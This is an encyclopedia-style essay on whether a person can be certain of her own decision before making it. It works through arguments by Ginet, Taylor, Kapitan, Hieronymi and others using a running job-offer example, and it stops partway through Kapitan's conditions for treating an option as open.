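# Arguments that a chooser cannot know its own decision before making it

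## Predicting a choice and making it

Several philosophers and scientists have argued that a person who is still deciding what to do cannot be certain what she will decide, even when an onlooker can be. The subject belongs mainly to the philosophy of action, which studies what it is to act for a reason, but decision theorists and people who study what a machine can calculate about itself have versions of the argument too.

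Ana has a job offer from a firm in another city and must accept or decline it by Friday. On Tuesday she is still undecided. The work is better than in her current job and the pay is about the same, but she would see much less of her friends. Her sister is already sure that Ana will accept, because she has watched Ana face choices like this for thirty years and knows which considerations Ana ends up giving the most weight. The sister may be wrong, but it isn't odd for her to be certain while Ana is still deciding, and her opinion doesn't affect Ana if she keeps it to herself.

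Suppose the sister tells Ana her forecast, and Ana becomes equally sure of it because she trusts her sister on this subject more than she trusts herself. Ana may go on thinking about the job much as before, having learned something about Friday. Her deciding may be over, since nothing remains for her to settle. Or the news may annoy her, and a forecast that was safe while it was private may now turn out wrong. These reactions are easy to confuse, partly because people say "I'm sure I'll take it" both when they have decided and when they have only looked at the evidence about themselves.

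### Two questions about Friday

Ana can ask "Will I accept?" just as anyone else could ask it about her, and answer from evidence: she has taken every comparable offer so far, she has been looking at flats in the new city, and her sister says she will. She can also ask "Shall I accept?", which she answers by considering the work, the pay and her friends. In *Prediction and Decision*, the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes the two questions by the reasons that bear on each, not by their grammar. In her example, a player expects to lose a match, either because her opponent is better or because she sees some advantage in losing and has decided to throw it. She believes she will lose in both cases, but she intends to lose only in the second. Hieronymi adds that nobody can ask the second, practical question about someone else. Ana's sister can ask whether Ana will accept and whether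 she ought to, but only Ana can settle whether to accept.

Predicting a choice differs from making it, but the same fact can bear on both. If Ana would love the work, that gives her a reason to accept and gives her sister evidence that she will. A prediction can also become a reason for acting. In Hieronymi's example, a player throws a match because she expects to lose it anyway and wants to save her strength.

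*Deliberation* is weighing reasons in order to settle what to do. Tomis Kapitan's *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* (1986) defines it similarly, as practical reasoning with a view to choosing a course of action. Working out what one will do is not deliberation in this sense. A *decision* is the event of settling what to do. It ends deliberation and leaves an *intention*, the state of being set on doing something. An intention can exist well before anyone acts on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of a reviewer who intends to write about a book he has not yet opened. Similarly, if Ana decides on Wednesday to accept, she has that intention from then on, though she does not write to the firm until Friday. A *prediction* is a view of what will happen that someone reaches from evidence, testimony or calculation, and not from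 reasons for acting. Her sister's view of what Ana will do on Friday is a prediction, and Ana's own view would be one too if she simply adopted her sister's.

A decision is different from a judgment about what would be best and from a prediction of what one will decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes a person who judges that they should get back to a conference paper but reads a mystery novel for another hour. Similarly, Ana might conclude that accepting is the better course without having decided to accept. Hieronymi gives a case involving prediction, in which neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, but her belief does not make her get up. To walk intentionally, and not as a puppet, she must at some point decide to walk, for some reason that she sees in walking.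 Likewise, however sure Ana is on Tuesday of what she will decide, she still has to decide by Friday how to answer the letter.

A person who has made a decision does have a view of the future. Once Ana has decided, she can normally say "I'll be taking it" with complete confidence, and nobody finds that strange. The puzzle is about certainty that she has before she decides and that does not come from deciding.

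### Certainty, knowledge and odds

Ana is certain that she will accept, in the sense that matters here, only if she has ruled out declining as a possibility. Isaac Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, calls this full belief and distinguishes it from a judgment of probability, even probability one. For example, someone considering an endless series of fair coin tosses will give probability one to the share of heads settling at a half, without ruling out a series in which it settles somewhere else.

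If Ana puts her chance of accepting at 95%, she still thinks she may decline. Whether a person can assign any such probability to her own options while choosing between them is a separate and much-debated question. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) reports that Levi and Wolfgang Spohn deny that she can, while James Joyce and Alan Hájek hold that she can. Levi treats the ban on certainty as the weak thesis and the ban on probabilities as the strong one, and one can accept the weak thesis while rejecting the strong.

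Assigning mere odds to one's own choice raises separate difficulties. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Katia Vavova discusses Berislav Marušić's case of a would-be marathon runner who has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on her as on a well-disciplined runner who has a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. Vavova argues that the runner herself should view the two situations differently, because sticking to the training, unlike winning the lottery, is up to her. The case raises a real problem about how to resolve to do something difficult. But the runner has not ruled out either outcome, so the arguments that deciding is incompatible with being certain need not apply to her.

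Certainty also differs from knowledge. Ana can be certain that she will accept the offer and be wrong, because the firm is about to withdraw it. Kapitan describes a man who does not deliberate about flying to Copenhagen tomorrow because he believes that he will not go. The man does not know this, since some emergency might call him there, but his belief is enough to keep the option out of his deliberation. If an argument shows only that Ana cannot know what she will decide, she may still be certain of it on grounds that fall short of knowledge. If the problem is with certainty itself, it arises whether she is right or mistaken.

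We must also allow for forgetting. In Kapitan's example, Mr. Hawkins decides at ten in the morning to take his son bowling at three. At 2:44, preoccupied with business, he starts to deliberate about whether to play golf instead. He has not given up his plan, and he accepts it at once when his secretary reminds him a minute later. Evidently, a person can deliberate about something already settled by a belief she isn't thinking about. For the question to be interesting, Ana must be aware of her certainty while she weighs the offer.

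### Fixed in advance and predictable in advance

The sister's certainty about Ana's choice may seem to require that something has already fixed it. *Determinism* is the thesis that the complete state of a system at one time, together with the laws, fixes every later state. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers (2009) write this as U_t = f(U_0), where U_0 is the state of the universe at some starting time, U_t is its state at any later time, and f expresses the laws. If the universe is deterministic, its state in 1900, for example, already fixes whether Ana accepts.

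Determinism differs from fatalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines as the view that some or all events will happen no matter what we do. If Ana were fated to have the new job, she would end up in it even if she turned it down. In a deterministic world, she gets the job because she decides to take it, and earlier states of the world fix that decision.

Determinism is also different from predictability, although people have often explained one by the other. In the early nineteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intelligence that knows every force and position in nature at one instant and calculates the whole future from them, and the philosopher Karl Popper later defined determinism in terms of prediction. *Causal Determinism* explains that neither implies the other. A system can obey deterministic laws and still be impossible for any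 finite predictor to predict, because tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. And parts of a world without deterministic laws may be very predictable. Ana's sister relies on thirty years of acquaintance, and learning that some events in physics happen by chance would give her no reason to doubt her prediction.

Ana can be a convinced determinist and still have no idea what she will do on Friday. She believes that whatever she will do is already determined. As Kapitan observes, it does not follow that she believes accepting is determined, or that she believes declining is.

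Whether a choice is predictable also depends on who is predicting it. Rummens and Cuypers distinguish an external predictor, who stands outside the universe and calculates what happens in it, from an embedded one, who is part of it. They argue that determinism guarantees predictability only for an external predictor, because an embedded predictor's prediction is a physical event with effects of its own. Those effects are often too small to matter, as when an astronomer ignores the pull that her calculations exert on Jupiter. Ana's sister is in nearly the same position until she phones Ana with her prediction. Ana is in a worse position than either, because she cannot keep a prediction from herself.

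The British brain scientist Donald MacKay used this difference to classify actions in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, an article from the 1950s. Earlier states of the body might fix both a sneeze and a choice between porridge and prunes for breakfast, and a silent observer with enough information might then forecast either. But MacKay thought that only the sneeze, once it is far enough along, could be forecast *to* the person without risk of contradiction. One may doubt that every voluntary act is like the breakfast choice, but it is coherent to suppose that the past fixes a choice and an onlooker can predict it, even though nobody can safely predict it to the chooser.

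### Four claims

With these distinctions in hand it is possible to pull apart four claims that discussions of the subject often run together.

1. Certainty about one's choice is incompatible with still making it. This is the *certainty thesis*; Carl Ginet argued in 1962 for a close relative of it, that one cannot know what one will decide before deciding.
2. Some predictions of a choice would not stay true if someone revealed them to the chooser.
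3. No prediction of a choice binds the chooser as it binds onlookers, where a prediction *binds* a person if she would be mistaken not to believe it. MacKay is its chief defender.
4. No machine can compute all its own future outputs in advance, as Popper argued in 1950.

Suppose that Ana is contrary and does the opposite of whatever her sister predicts. Any forecast of Friday's choice that her sister tells her will then be wrong. This one case shows that some predictions fail when the chooser hears them, but it does not show whether certainty ends deliberation. Testing that thesis requires a case in which Ana believes her sister completely and still keeps thinking about the job until she sees for herself why it is worth taking. If such a case is possible, the certainty thesis is false, no matter how many contrary people there are.

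The reverse is also possible. Suppose nobody defies a prediction after hearing it, so every true prediction stays true when the chooser hears it. Ana hears that she will accept an offer, keeps weighing it, and accepts. She was never certain that she would accept, because hearing a prediction does not guarantee believing it. Her case therefore leaves open the possibility that certainty would have stopped her deliberating.

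Whether a prediction binds someone, in the sense that they would be mistaken to reject it, is a separate question from whether it stays true once the chooser hears it. Suppose Ana will accept if she comes to believe that she will, and will otherwise decline. Her sister tells her that she will accept, and she believes it and accepts. The prediction stayed true after Ana heard it, but it did not bind her, because if she had rejected it she would have declined and so made no mistake. It did bind an uncle abroad whose opinions never reach her, because she would still have accepted if he had rejected it.

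A steadier Ana would eventually accept no matter what she heard or what she believed about it in the meantime. She would be mistaken not to believe her sister, just as the uncle would, so the prediction binds this chooser. The sister's forecasts to a contrary cousin would still fail. The case also doesn't refute the certainty thesis, because there might be a truth about Friday that Ana would be wrong to doubt on Tuesday but could not be certain of while she was still deciding.

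The claim about machines is the least related to the others. Ana got her certainty from her sister, not by calculation, so she could have had it even if no machine can compute all its own outputs. A machine that must fail on one obscure output might also still predict its answer to every job offer correctly. Conversely, if Ana were a program that could work out everything she would ever do, the certainty thesis could still be true, and her deliberation would end when she reached the result for Friday. She might even be a program that defies only her sister. Then every forecast her sister announced to her would fail, but her own calculation would be correct, because it provokes no defiance.

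## Knowing an intention before forming it

In *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958), the philosopher Stuart Hampshire and the legal theorist H. L. A. Hart distinguished two ways a person can be certain of what she will do. Ana can look at the evidence about herself, as her sister does, or she can decide. Hieronymi credits Hampshire with the image of these as two routes to a view of one's own future. Hampshire and Hart held that a person who has a decision to make can become certain only by making it.

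They also made the stronger claim that someone who is certain of her own future action on evidence alone must think of that action as to some degree involuntary. Suppose Ana knows from experience that she will blush if the director of the firm praises her. She can know this in advance because she does not blush for a reason and has nothing to decide. But whether she accepts the job depends on whether she finds the case for it good enough, and she is still examining that case. If she lets the evidence about herself settle the question now, she seems to be treating her acceptance like the blush, as something that will happen whatever she concludes.

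In the encyclopedia article *Self-Prediction*, Oldenquist (1967) describes the resulting dilemma. If someone thinks she knows what she will try to do tomorrow, either she has already decided or she believes that it is not up to her, and in both cases she has nothing left to decide. Oldenquist finds the dilemma in Hampshire's *Thought and Action*, in Ginet and in D. F. Pears's collection *Freedom and the Will*.

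But Ana's evidence may be evidence about how she will decide. Her sister expects her to accept because she thinks the work will win Ana over. If Ana comes to agree, she expects to accept *by* deciding to, and her acceptance still depends on her decision in a way that the blush never did. Oldenquist points out that believing you will do something differs from believing that it is not up to you. He thinks that either belief prevents deliberation, but that each claim needs its own argument. Kapitan describes a man in a room with a single door, which he believes is locked. The man knows that at eleven o'clock the door will either fly open or stay locked, but he has no idea which. He still cannot deliberate about whether to open it, because he thinks that nothing he decides will make any difference.

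Imlay (1966), in *The Freedom of Intentional Action and the Concept of Responsibility*, disputed the other half of Hampshire and Hart's view, that deciding makes a person certain of what she will do. He argued that people are directly aware of their intentions but know their actions only by observation. A blindfolded man with no feeling in his hand can know that he intends to write a cheque and that he is trying to, but he would have to see or feel what he is doing to know that he is actually writing one. Imlay also rejected Hampshire and Hart's more cautious claim, that anyone who intends to do something must believe that she will at least try. He replied that a reluctant person may intend to do something partly because he is convinced that he won't have to try. This objection works only if "try" means "make an effort", and Imlay admits that the person must be ready to spend some energy.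 The cheque example raises a more serious objection, because Ginet's argument relies on what a decision enables a person to know.

### Ginet's argument that decisions have no causes

Carl Ginet argues in *Can the Will Be Caused?* (1962) that decisions cannot be caused, because people cannot know their own decisions in advance.

1. Nobody can know what she will decide before she decides it.
2. If decisions could have causes, a person could know what she will decide before she decides it.
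3. Therefore, decisions cannot have causes.

The "cannot" is conceptual. Ginet meant that the idea of foreseeing one's own decision makes no sense, like the idea of a married bachelor. His conclusion follows from his premises, so anyone who thinks that decisions have causes must reject at least one of the premises.

Ginet supported the first premise with an account of deciding. As Kapitan reports it, a decision is a change from uncertainty into a kind of knowledge. On Tuesday Ana does not know whether she will accept. When she decides, she does know, and on Ginet's view this is the point of deciding. If she already knew, nothing she did afterward could have that point, so nothing she did would count as making the decision. Hunt (1997), in *Two Problems with Knowing the Future*, quotes Ginet applying this to what other people can believe about the chooser. If Ana's sister believes that Ana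 already knows what she will attempt, the sister cannot regard anything Ana does as deciding to attempt it.

The second premise rests on a common view about causes. If earlier events are sufficient for Ana's decision, someone who knew those events and the laws connecting them to the decision could work it out in advance. The premise adds that Ana herself could do this.

If Ginet's argument works, its conclusion extends to actions that depend on decisions. Oldenquist argues this from the principle that whatever is sufficient for an event must include everything necessary for it. If Ana cannot accept the job without deciding to, any complete set of causes for her acceptance includes her decision. Ginet's argument implies that nothing caused her decision, so nothing that happened before it was sufficient for her acceptance. Determinism would therefore be false whenever anyone acted on a decision.

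### Taylor's version

Two years later Richard Taylor published a similar argument in *Deliberation and Foreknowledge* (1964). Lee (2004), in *Taylor's Deliberation Argument*, sets it out for students in four lines, which come to this:

1. People can deliberate about whether they will do something.
2. If it is possible for people to know beforehand what they will do, they cannot deliberate about it.
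3. If determinism is true, it is possible for people to know beforehand what they will do.
4. Therefore, determinism is false.

Ginet's argument is about deciding and knowing in advance what one will decide, whereas Taylor's is about deliberating, which may go on for days, and knowing in advance what one will *do*. Taylor's argument also has a different basis, which is that a person can know what she is going to do only by inferring it or deciding it, and that she cannot deliberate in either case. If Ana has decided, her deliberation is over. If she has inferred that she will accept, then, on Hunt's reconstruction, she has relied on facts that she takes to hold however her deliberation turns out.

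Hunt replies that people come to believe things about their future actions in other ways, such as visiting fortune-tellers or reading tea leaves, and that a blow on the head or a hypnotist might also produce such a belief. These beliefs need not be knowledge, but Hunt argues that belief is enough to raise the problem, and Kapitan notes that Taylor saw that his reasoning applied to belief. A defender of Taylor could say that someone who trusts a fortune-teller is inferring the future from what she hears, but this is harder to say about the blow on the head. The claim about inference is also doubtful, because Ana might infer that she will accept from the fact that she will think hard about the work and her friends and will find the work more important. She would then be relying on the course of her deliberation, not on facts independent of it.

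Taylor also held that a person who deliberates must assume that nothing has yet determined her choice. If so, a determinist contradicts herself whenever she deliberates. Kapitan tests this with the example of Nadia, who is choosing among 32 flavours of ice cream. An astrologer has told her that it is already determined that she will not choose a certain flavour. She believes him, but she doesn't know which flavour it is. On Taylor's view she can no longer deliberate, because she believes that one of the flavours is already ruled out. Kapitan finds this unreasonable, since Nadia is hungry, has likes and dislikes, and will get a good ice cream only if she thinks about which one to order. He argues that deliberation instead requires that none of her beliefs settle whether she will choose any particular flavour. A determinist can meet that condition, since she can believe that her choice is determined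 without knowing which flavour she will choose.

### From "she cannot know it" to "nothing causes it"

Ginet and Taylor both infer that if something has causes, the person concerned could know about it beforehand. A. J. Stenner challenged this inference in *On Predicting Our Future* (1964). According to Oldenquist, Stenner objected that an event can be predictable in principle without being predictable in every possible circumstance. An onlooker might be able to discover a decision's causes and use them to predict it, even if the chooser could not.

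One person can know some ordinary facts that another cannot. A patient in dreamless sleep cannot know at the time that she is asleep. The nurse beside her can, and nobody concludes that the patient's sleep has no causes. *Fatalism and Deliberation* (1988) compares reasoning like Ginet's with an argument that scientific discoveries have no causes, because if they did, people could predict them and so know a thing before its discovery, and nobody can discover what is already known. The comparison is damaging because it is hard to believe that this argument shows anything about the causes of discoveries. At most it shows that people who are going to make a discovery cannot already have made it.

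Ginet's first premise gives a reason to doubt his second. Suppose that some set of causes, C, is sufficient for Ana's decision to accept. According to the first premise, she can make that decision only if she does not already know what it will be. If that is true, C guarantees her ignorance as well as her decision, so C must include whatever keeps her from knowing. The fact that her decision has sufficient causes therefore does not show that she could know it in advance.

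If Ana's sister has calculated Ana's decision from its causes and locked the prediction in a drawer, Ana could break the lock and read it before deciding. But her sister assumed the drawer would stay shut, and reading the prediction changes the causes. If Ana can read it, believe it, and still go on to decide as it predicts, Ginet's first premise is false. If she cannot, her decision depended on her not having read it, and the argument still fails, because the fact that the decision had causes does not show that she could have known it in advance.

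Oldenquist describes a further obstacle to the second premise. After Ana has predicted her decision from its causes, she has to check that the prediction will not lead her to decide otherwise. The result of that check is a new thought that might also influence her, so she has to check its effects too, and so on without end. She could escape this regress if it were a law that thoughts about her own predictions never affect her choices, since Oldenquist allows her unlimited knowledge of the laws. But people do change their minds on hearing what they are about to do, so a defender of the second premise cannot simply assume such a law.

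Taylor's argument has a different flaw, in the second line of Lee's version. According to that line, a person cannot deliberate about what she will do if it is even *possible* for her to know it. The weaker claim, that she cannot deliberate if she does know, is plausible. But the stronger claim doesn't follow, just as nobody can read while asleep, yet people who could be asleep can still read. If we use the weaker claim, determinism implies only that Ana could come to know what she will do, and that she could not then deliberate about it. Since she doesn't know, she can deliberate, even if determinism is true.

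Ginet's support for his first premise also proves less than it may seem to. If deciding is a passage from uncertainty to knowledge, Ana cannot know what she will do and still decide to do it, but she could know what she will do and never decide. Her sister might convince her on Tuesday, with excellent evidence, that she will take the job, and Ana might then drift into taking it without making a decision. She would have known what she was going to do, but there would have been no decision to know about.

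### Replies to the first premise

Several early critics disputed the first premise. John Canfield replied to Ginet within the year in *Knowing about Future Decisions* (1962). J. W. Roxbee Cox followed with *Can I Know Beforehand What I Am Going to Decide?* (1963), and Michael Stocker with *Knowledge, Causation and Decision* (1968). In *Can God Make up His Mind?* (1984), Kapitan classifies the earlier objections and finds most of them inconclusive.

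Some critics object that people foresee the decisions of others. Kapitan answers that Ginet's premise concerns only what a person can know about herself. Other critics appeal to conditional knowledge. Ana may be sure that she would accept an offer if the firm doubled the pay, but until she hears about the pay, she cannot infer from this what she will decide. Still others appeal to weakness of will, as when a man who has sworn off alcohol knows that he will decide to drink at the party. Kapitan replies that the man may already intend to drink while also intending to abstain, since people can have conflicting intentions.

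Kapitan thinks one of Stocker's cases is more promising. A man who is engaged to be married hates winter sports, but his fiancée loves to ski. He knows that his tastes and values will come to resemble hers, so he also knows that he will decide to go skiing next winter. Kapitan questions whether the man knows that he will change so much. He also suggests that the man may be so eager to please her that he already intends to go, or that next winter he will find himself with the intention without having chosen between options.

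These answers rely on a distinction between forming a decision and rehearsing it. In Kapitan's example, he decides at night to go swimming at nine the next morning, and when he wakes he thinks of it again with the same resolve. He knew at night that he would have this thought, but in having it he does not make up his mind a second time. Oldenquist explains apparent foreknowledge in a similar way. Someone who claims to know a future decision may have decided already and be thinking of the moment when she will announce it. She may have decided tentatively, planning to review the matter at the last minute. If she never reviews it, she only reaffirms her earlier decision, and if she does, Oldenquist says, she cannot know how the review will come out. Or she may be mistaking a good guess for knowledge.

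Each of these explanations fits some cases. If Ana says on Tuesday that she knows she will decide to accept, she may well have already decided without admitting it. But a defender of Ginet cannot say this about every case without independent evidence that the person has the intention. The man who hates skiing has bought no skis and made no plans, and he would turn down an invitation today. If he is said to intend already to ski merely because he is sure he will decide to, then no example could count against the premise, and it would be true only because of how its defenders use the word "intend". Kapitan does not go that far, and says he is unsure whether the premise is a law of decision-making.

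Oldenquist criticises Ginet's account of deciding instead of offering a counterexample. He asks what a person could come to know by deciding. It cannot be what she will do, because she may still falter, change her mind or die overnight. Oldenquist concludes that she learns nothing beyond the decision itself. This weakens Ginet's support for the premise, because Ginet treated deciding as a way of finding out about the future. It is also consistent with Imlay's example of the man with the cheque, who is sure of what he intends but has to look to see what he is doing.

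Hunt objects that Ginet treats believing and intending as too similar. He reads Ginet as thinking that if Ana already believes she will accept, she already has what deciding would give her. But believing that she will accept does not amount to intending to. The two states may differ in content, since a belief has the form "I will accept" and an intention is closer to "let me accept", or they may be different attitudes to the same content. Either way, Ana can have the belief without the intention, so deciding would still give her something new. Hunt takes much of this reply from Alvin Goldman's *A Theory of Human Action* (1970).

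Someone sympathetic to Ginet could accept that deciding produces an intention and add that it must also end uncertainty, so that nobody can make a decision without first being uncertain. This position is coherent, but it now needs an argument. Most decisions end a period of uncertainty, but it does not follow that all of them must, just as people can eat without being hungry even though most meals end a period of hunger.

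### What remains without the claim about causes

Many philosophers who never accepted Ginet's conclusion have kept some form of his first premise. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, describes the view that deliberation excludes foreknowledge of one's choice as popular. Its defenders usually qualify it. Hunt's earlier article *Omniprescient Agency* (1992) mentions two qualifications, that the person must still have the knowledge while she deliberates and that she must be fully conscious of it. Suppose a fortune-teller with real powers told Ana in January that she would decide in June to accept a job, and by June Ana had forgotten the prediction. Contrary to what Ginet said, she knew her decision before she made it, but she could still deliberate in June like anyone else.

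In 1976 Richard La Croix used the premise to argue that an all-knowing God cannot decide anything, but he needed only a weak form of it. In Kapitan's restatement, anyone who makes a decision must at *some* earlier time not have known what it would be. Ana meets this condition because she had forgotten by June, but a God who has always known everything does not meet it.

Kapitan himself replaces the requirement of ignorance with one about how the deliberator sees her own situation. In his example, a hiker stops at a fork in the path, and a companion asks which way he will go. The hiker says he can't tell, because he hasn't made up his mind. Kapitan proposes that a person regards an option as open only if she assumes that she does not yet believe either that she will choose it or that she won't. This allows for the forgetful Mr. Hawkins, who assumes he has no view on the matter while he is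 thinking about golf.

Kapitan derives this condition from a more basic one. When Ana regards accepting as open, she assumes that nothing she believes implies that she will accept or that she won't. The belief "I will accept" obviously implies that she will. So if she is minimally rational and regards accepting as open, she must assume that she has no such belief. This derivation does not involve the causes of her choice, and it applies to false beliefs as much as to knowledge. It supports something close to the certainty thesis, which Isaac Levi reached by a related argument, starting from the idea that certainty removes options.

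Hunt accepts that a deliberator must regard her options as open relative to some of her beliefs, but he asks why these should include the belief that she will accept. They might include only her beliefs about what would make her accept regardless of what she decided. Ana could then be sure that she will accept, yet believe that nothing forces her to and that she still has the power to decline. In Hunt's view, a person who infers "I have no alternative" from "I will do it" is usually making the fatalist's mistake. "Necessarily, if I am going to accept, I am going to accept" is true, but it does not follow that if I am going to accept, I necessarily will.

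## Deciding while already certain

If Hunt is right, Ana should be able to decide to accept the job while already sure that she will. Hieronymi argues that people do this and that it is often perfectly reasonable. Philosophers writing about self-prediction usually discuss someone like Professor Procrastinate, who has strong reasons to write a review but predicts that he won't. Hieronymi calls such cases unhappy and starts from happy ones, in which a person predicts that she will do what she thinks she should.

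Someone may be certain that she will marry her partner because she knows what she cares about and what she finds convincing. Her best friend may be certain on the same grounds. She still has to decide, and it would be unreasonable not to, since there will be no wedding unless she does. Hieronymi offers such cases as counterexamples to the view that being certain of some part of the future makes it impossible, irrational or somehow problematic to decide about it. Hieronymi traces this view to an idea inherited from Kant, that predicting and deciding belong to separate points of view, so a person must set aside her prediction to decide.

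### Certain and impervious

An outcome is *impervious* to a person's decisions if nothing she decides makes any difference to it. Everyone will die some day, so it makes no sense to deliberate about whether to. Hieronymi recommends a "fatalistic attitude" to such outcomes, which means accepting that they do not depend on one's decisions and planning around them. Death is also certain, but an outcome needn't be certain to leave nothing to decide. A patient might have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of developing into a terminal illness, whatever she does. She isn't certain of the outcome, yet she has no more reason to deliberate about whether to fall ill than about whether to die some day.

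Ana's case would be the reverse, certain but not impervious. If she fatalistically waited to see whether a letter of acceptance went out, none would go out.

An opponent may reply that a decision needs alternatives. Ana is answering a yes-or-no question, so she must see two possible answers and seemingly must regard the future as open, which appears to conflict with being certain of it. Hieronymi answers that this argument relies on two senses of "open". To decide, Ana must think that what happens depends on her decision, but she need not be in doubt about what will happen, because she may be certain how she will decide. She also need not entertain, in any robust sense, a future in which she declines, just as someone who settles whether twice two is four doesn't entertain its being something else. The comparison with arithmetic is not very convincing, since a person weighing a job offer usually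 does imagine turning it down. But Ana can imagine that without believing that it may happen, as people imagine winning a lottery they haven't entered.

### A friend's word

A natural objection is that the person in a happy case has already decided. Ana's sister predicts Ana's choice by asking how Ana will respond to the work, the pay and the distance from her friends. If Ana asks herself the same thing, she has to consider those facts, and once she finds them convincing, she seems to have made up her mind. Her certainty would then be what philosophers call practical knowledge, the knowledge of what one will do that comes from deciding to do it.

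The opponent can say something similar about a person who commits to something difficult, such as testifying in court, partly because she is certain that her resolve will hold. She is certain only that she will persevere *if* she decides to testify, and not yet that she will decide to.

Hieronymi answers the objection with an example involving testimony. Someone is considering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend, or her therapist, is confident that she will, and she trusts them enough to believe it. "Yes, I know I will," she admits. But the decision is complicated and momentous, and she does not yet see the reasons for adopting as her friend expects her to. She believes she will adopt because her friend says so, not because she finds those reasons convincing, so her belief cannot be a decision she has already made for those reasons. Her belief is also about the decision she has yet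 to make, rather than about what would follow if she made it.

One can check that she has not decided by asking her why she is going to adopt. If she had decided, she could give her reasons for adopting, or at least say that she wants to. But she can only say why she *believes* that she will, which is that her friend knows her well.

Pendergraft, in *Against deliberation restrictions*, uses the example of a lawsuit to reach the same conclusion. Gavin is one of many plaintiffs, and the defendants offer each of them a settlement in turn. All the others accept, under an oath not to disclose the terms. Gavin is last and has no reason to think he will answer differently, so he comes to know that he will accept before he learns what the offer is. He can hardly have decided already on the merits of terms he has not seen. In a variation, Gavin has a day to think about the offer, tells his wife the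 terms, and learns from her that he will accept.

Pendergraft says that people usually learn what they will do by deciding, which is why it would sound odd for a governor to announce that he is going to reprieve a prisoner as a result of deliberations he has not yet begun. Gavin has settled only what he will do. Someone might object that he is not deliberating when he reads the terms, and only wants to explain why he will accept. Pendergraft replies that Gavin would then have to have chosen before he knew the terms, which is an odd thing to say. Pendergraft overlooks the possibility that Gavin will choose later without deliberating. But if Gavin accepts because of what he finds in the terms, he is deliberating, since he settles what to do by weighing them.

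A defender of the certainty thesis might say instead that a person must suspend her belief in the prediction while she decides. Hieronymi thinks that, on the contrary, the person's confidence in her friend can only grow as she gradually comes to see the reasons for adopting: "they really do know me well".

### Certain or very confident

But if her confidence can grow, perhaps it was not complete. She might only be gaining further grounds for what she was already certain of, but the wording of the case leaves this unclear. In the April 2026 draft she "confidently" believes her friend, while in *Decision and Prediction* (Hieronymi 2026), the handout for a talk the following month, she is said to "fully believe" the prediction. Therapists make mistakes, and a sensible client knows this. In any realistic version of the case, she is very confident but has not ruled out deciding against adoption,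 so she is not certain in the sense the thesis requires. Gavin, too, may know what he will do without being certain of it.

The difference matters because a defender of the certainty thesis can accept that people deliberate when they are less than certain what they will do. Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, gives the example of a writer who knows from experience that he won't finish a paper without a firm deadline. He should still consider the reasons for finishing it, because this time thinking about them might be the first step towards doing so. In Baker's view, certainty rules out rational deliberation, but foreknowledge doesn't. Pendergraft doubts that the difference can matter. If Gavin can deliberate when he has good grounds for believing that he will accept, why would even better grounds stop him? But certainty differs from confidence in more than the strength of its grounds,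 because only someone who is certain has ruled out the alternative.

Suppose, then, that Ana's sister has never been wrong about her, and that Ana really does rule out declining. Ana can still weigh the offer honestly if she would decline were the reasons to favour declining, but is certain that they won't. Similarly, a man who is certain that his keys are in his pocket would look elsewhere if he found the pocket empty, but he is certain that it isn't. This possibility is overlooked if one argues that either Ana would decline if the reasons turned out badly, and so has not ruled it out, or she would accept whatever she found, and so is only pretending to weigh the offer.

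But suppose she learns on Wednesday that a close friend is ill and will need her nearby. If she gives this its full weight, she may begin to doubt her sister's prediction and lose her certainty. If she stays certain, then before thinking it through she already expects that the illness won't change her answer. That expectation could easily bias her, but it doesn't have to. A student who has looked up the answer to a sum can still work through it honestly, and she has to choose between the book's answer and her own only if they differ.

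In a happy case they never disagree. One coherent case is enough to refute a claim of incompatibility, so if Ana is fully certain, the testimony case refutes the claim that nobody can weigh reasons and reach a decision while certain of the result. It is less effective against the view that deciding *between* options requires treating each of them as something one might still choose, because Ana can consider declining but no longer thinks that she might do it.

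### The walk at 7:30

Hieronymi also extends her brain-chip example. Someone who has trouble keeping up her morning walks pays the neuroscientists a small fee to make her decide, at 7:30 every day, to go for a walk. She is confident they will succeed. One morning she notices the dreary weather, the warm coffee and the chance of a sunny walk in the afternoon, and decides to stay on the couch. She still expects the scientists to change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks, "eh, fine, I'll go for a walk."

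Even if she decided to walk when she paid the fee, as the opponent may say, she has abandoned that decision by 7:20, so it cannot be what makes her leave. Certainty is also easier to imagine in this case, because a reliable device leaves less room for doubt than a therapist's opinion.

In the draft's version, though, her attitudes at 7:20 are hard to reconcile. She has decided to stay in but is sure that she will go out. Perhaps she has decided to stay in only until the scientists intervene. The handout's version is easier to accept, because in it she merely loses her resolve.

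The walk is also weak evidence that a person can deliberate about a decision she is already certain of, though it may show that she can make such a decision. She won't go unless she decides to, but her decision doesn't depend on what she thinks beforehand about the coffee and the weather, because the chip will produce it anyway. Pendergraft counts something similar among the real barriers to deliberation: a person who knows that a neuroscientist will force her to vote for a particular candidate cannot deliberate about which one to vote for. The adoption is different, because the friend's prediction is about how the person will come to see the reasons.

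### Unwelcome predictions

In the unhappy cases, a person has evidence that she will do one thing but reasons to do another. Hieronymi attributes the problem to this conflict, not to certainty itself. Procrastinate can try to remove the conflict by making a side bet that he will finish the review, or he can take the next best option and decline the invitation.

White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, defends planning of this kind. Someone who expects to say something cruel if she rings her mother on Mother's Day may do better not to ring. The certainty thesis allows her to use a prediction about a later choice in making this one, because the thesis concerns only the choice that a person is now making. White limits what such predictions can justify. In an example of his that Hieronymi discusses, Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets, betrays a friend's secret now, when it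 will win him favour with the popular crowd, on the grounds that he would eventually betray it anyway. White objects that Pierre is treating his disloyalty as an opportunity. The objection would not apply if Pierre revealed the secret early because he expected to do more damage by revealing it later.

### What a deliberator must presume open

The assumption that nothing one believes settles what one will do is only half of Kapitan's account. On the full account, a person presumes that an action is open to her if and only if she presumes two things:

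1. *Efficacy*: she would do it if and only if she chose to.
2. *Contingency*: no set of her beliefs implies that she will do it, and none implies that she won't.

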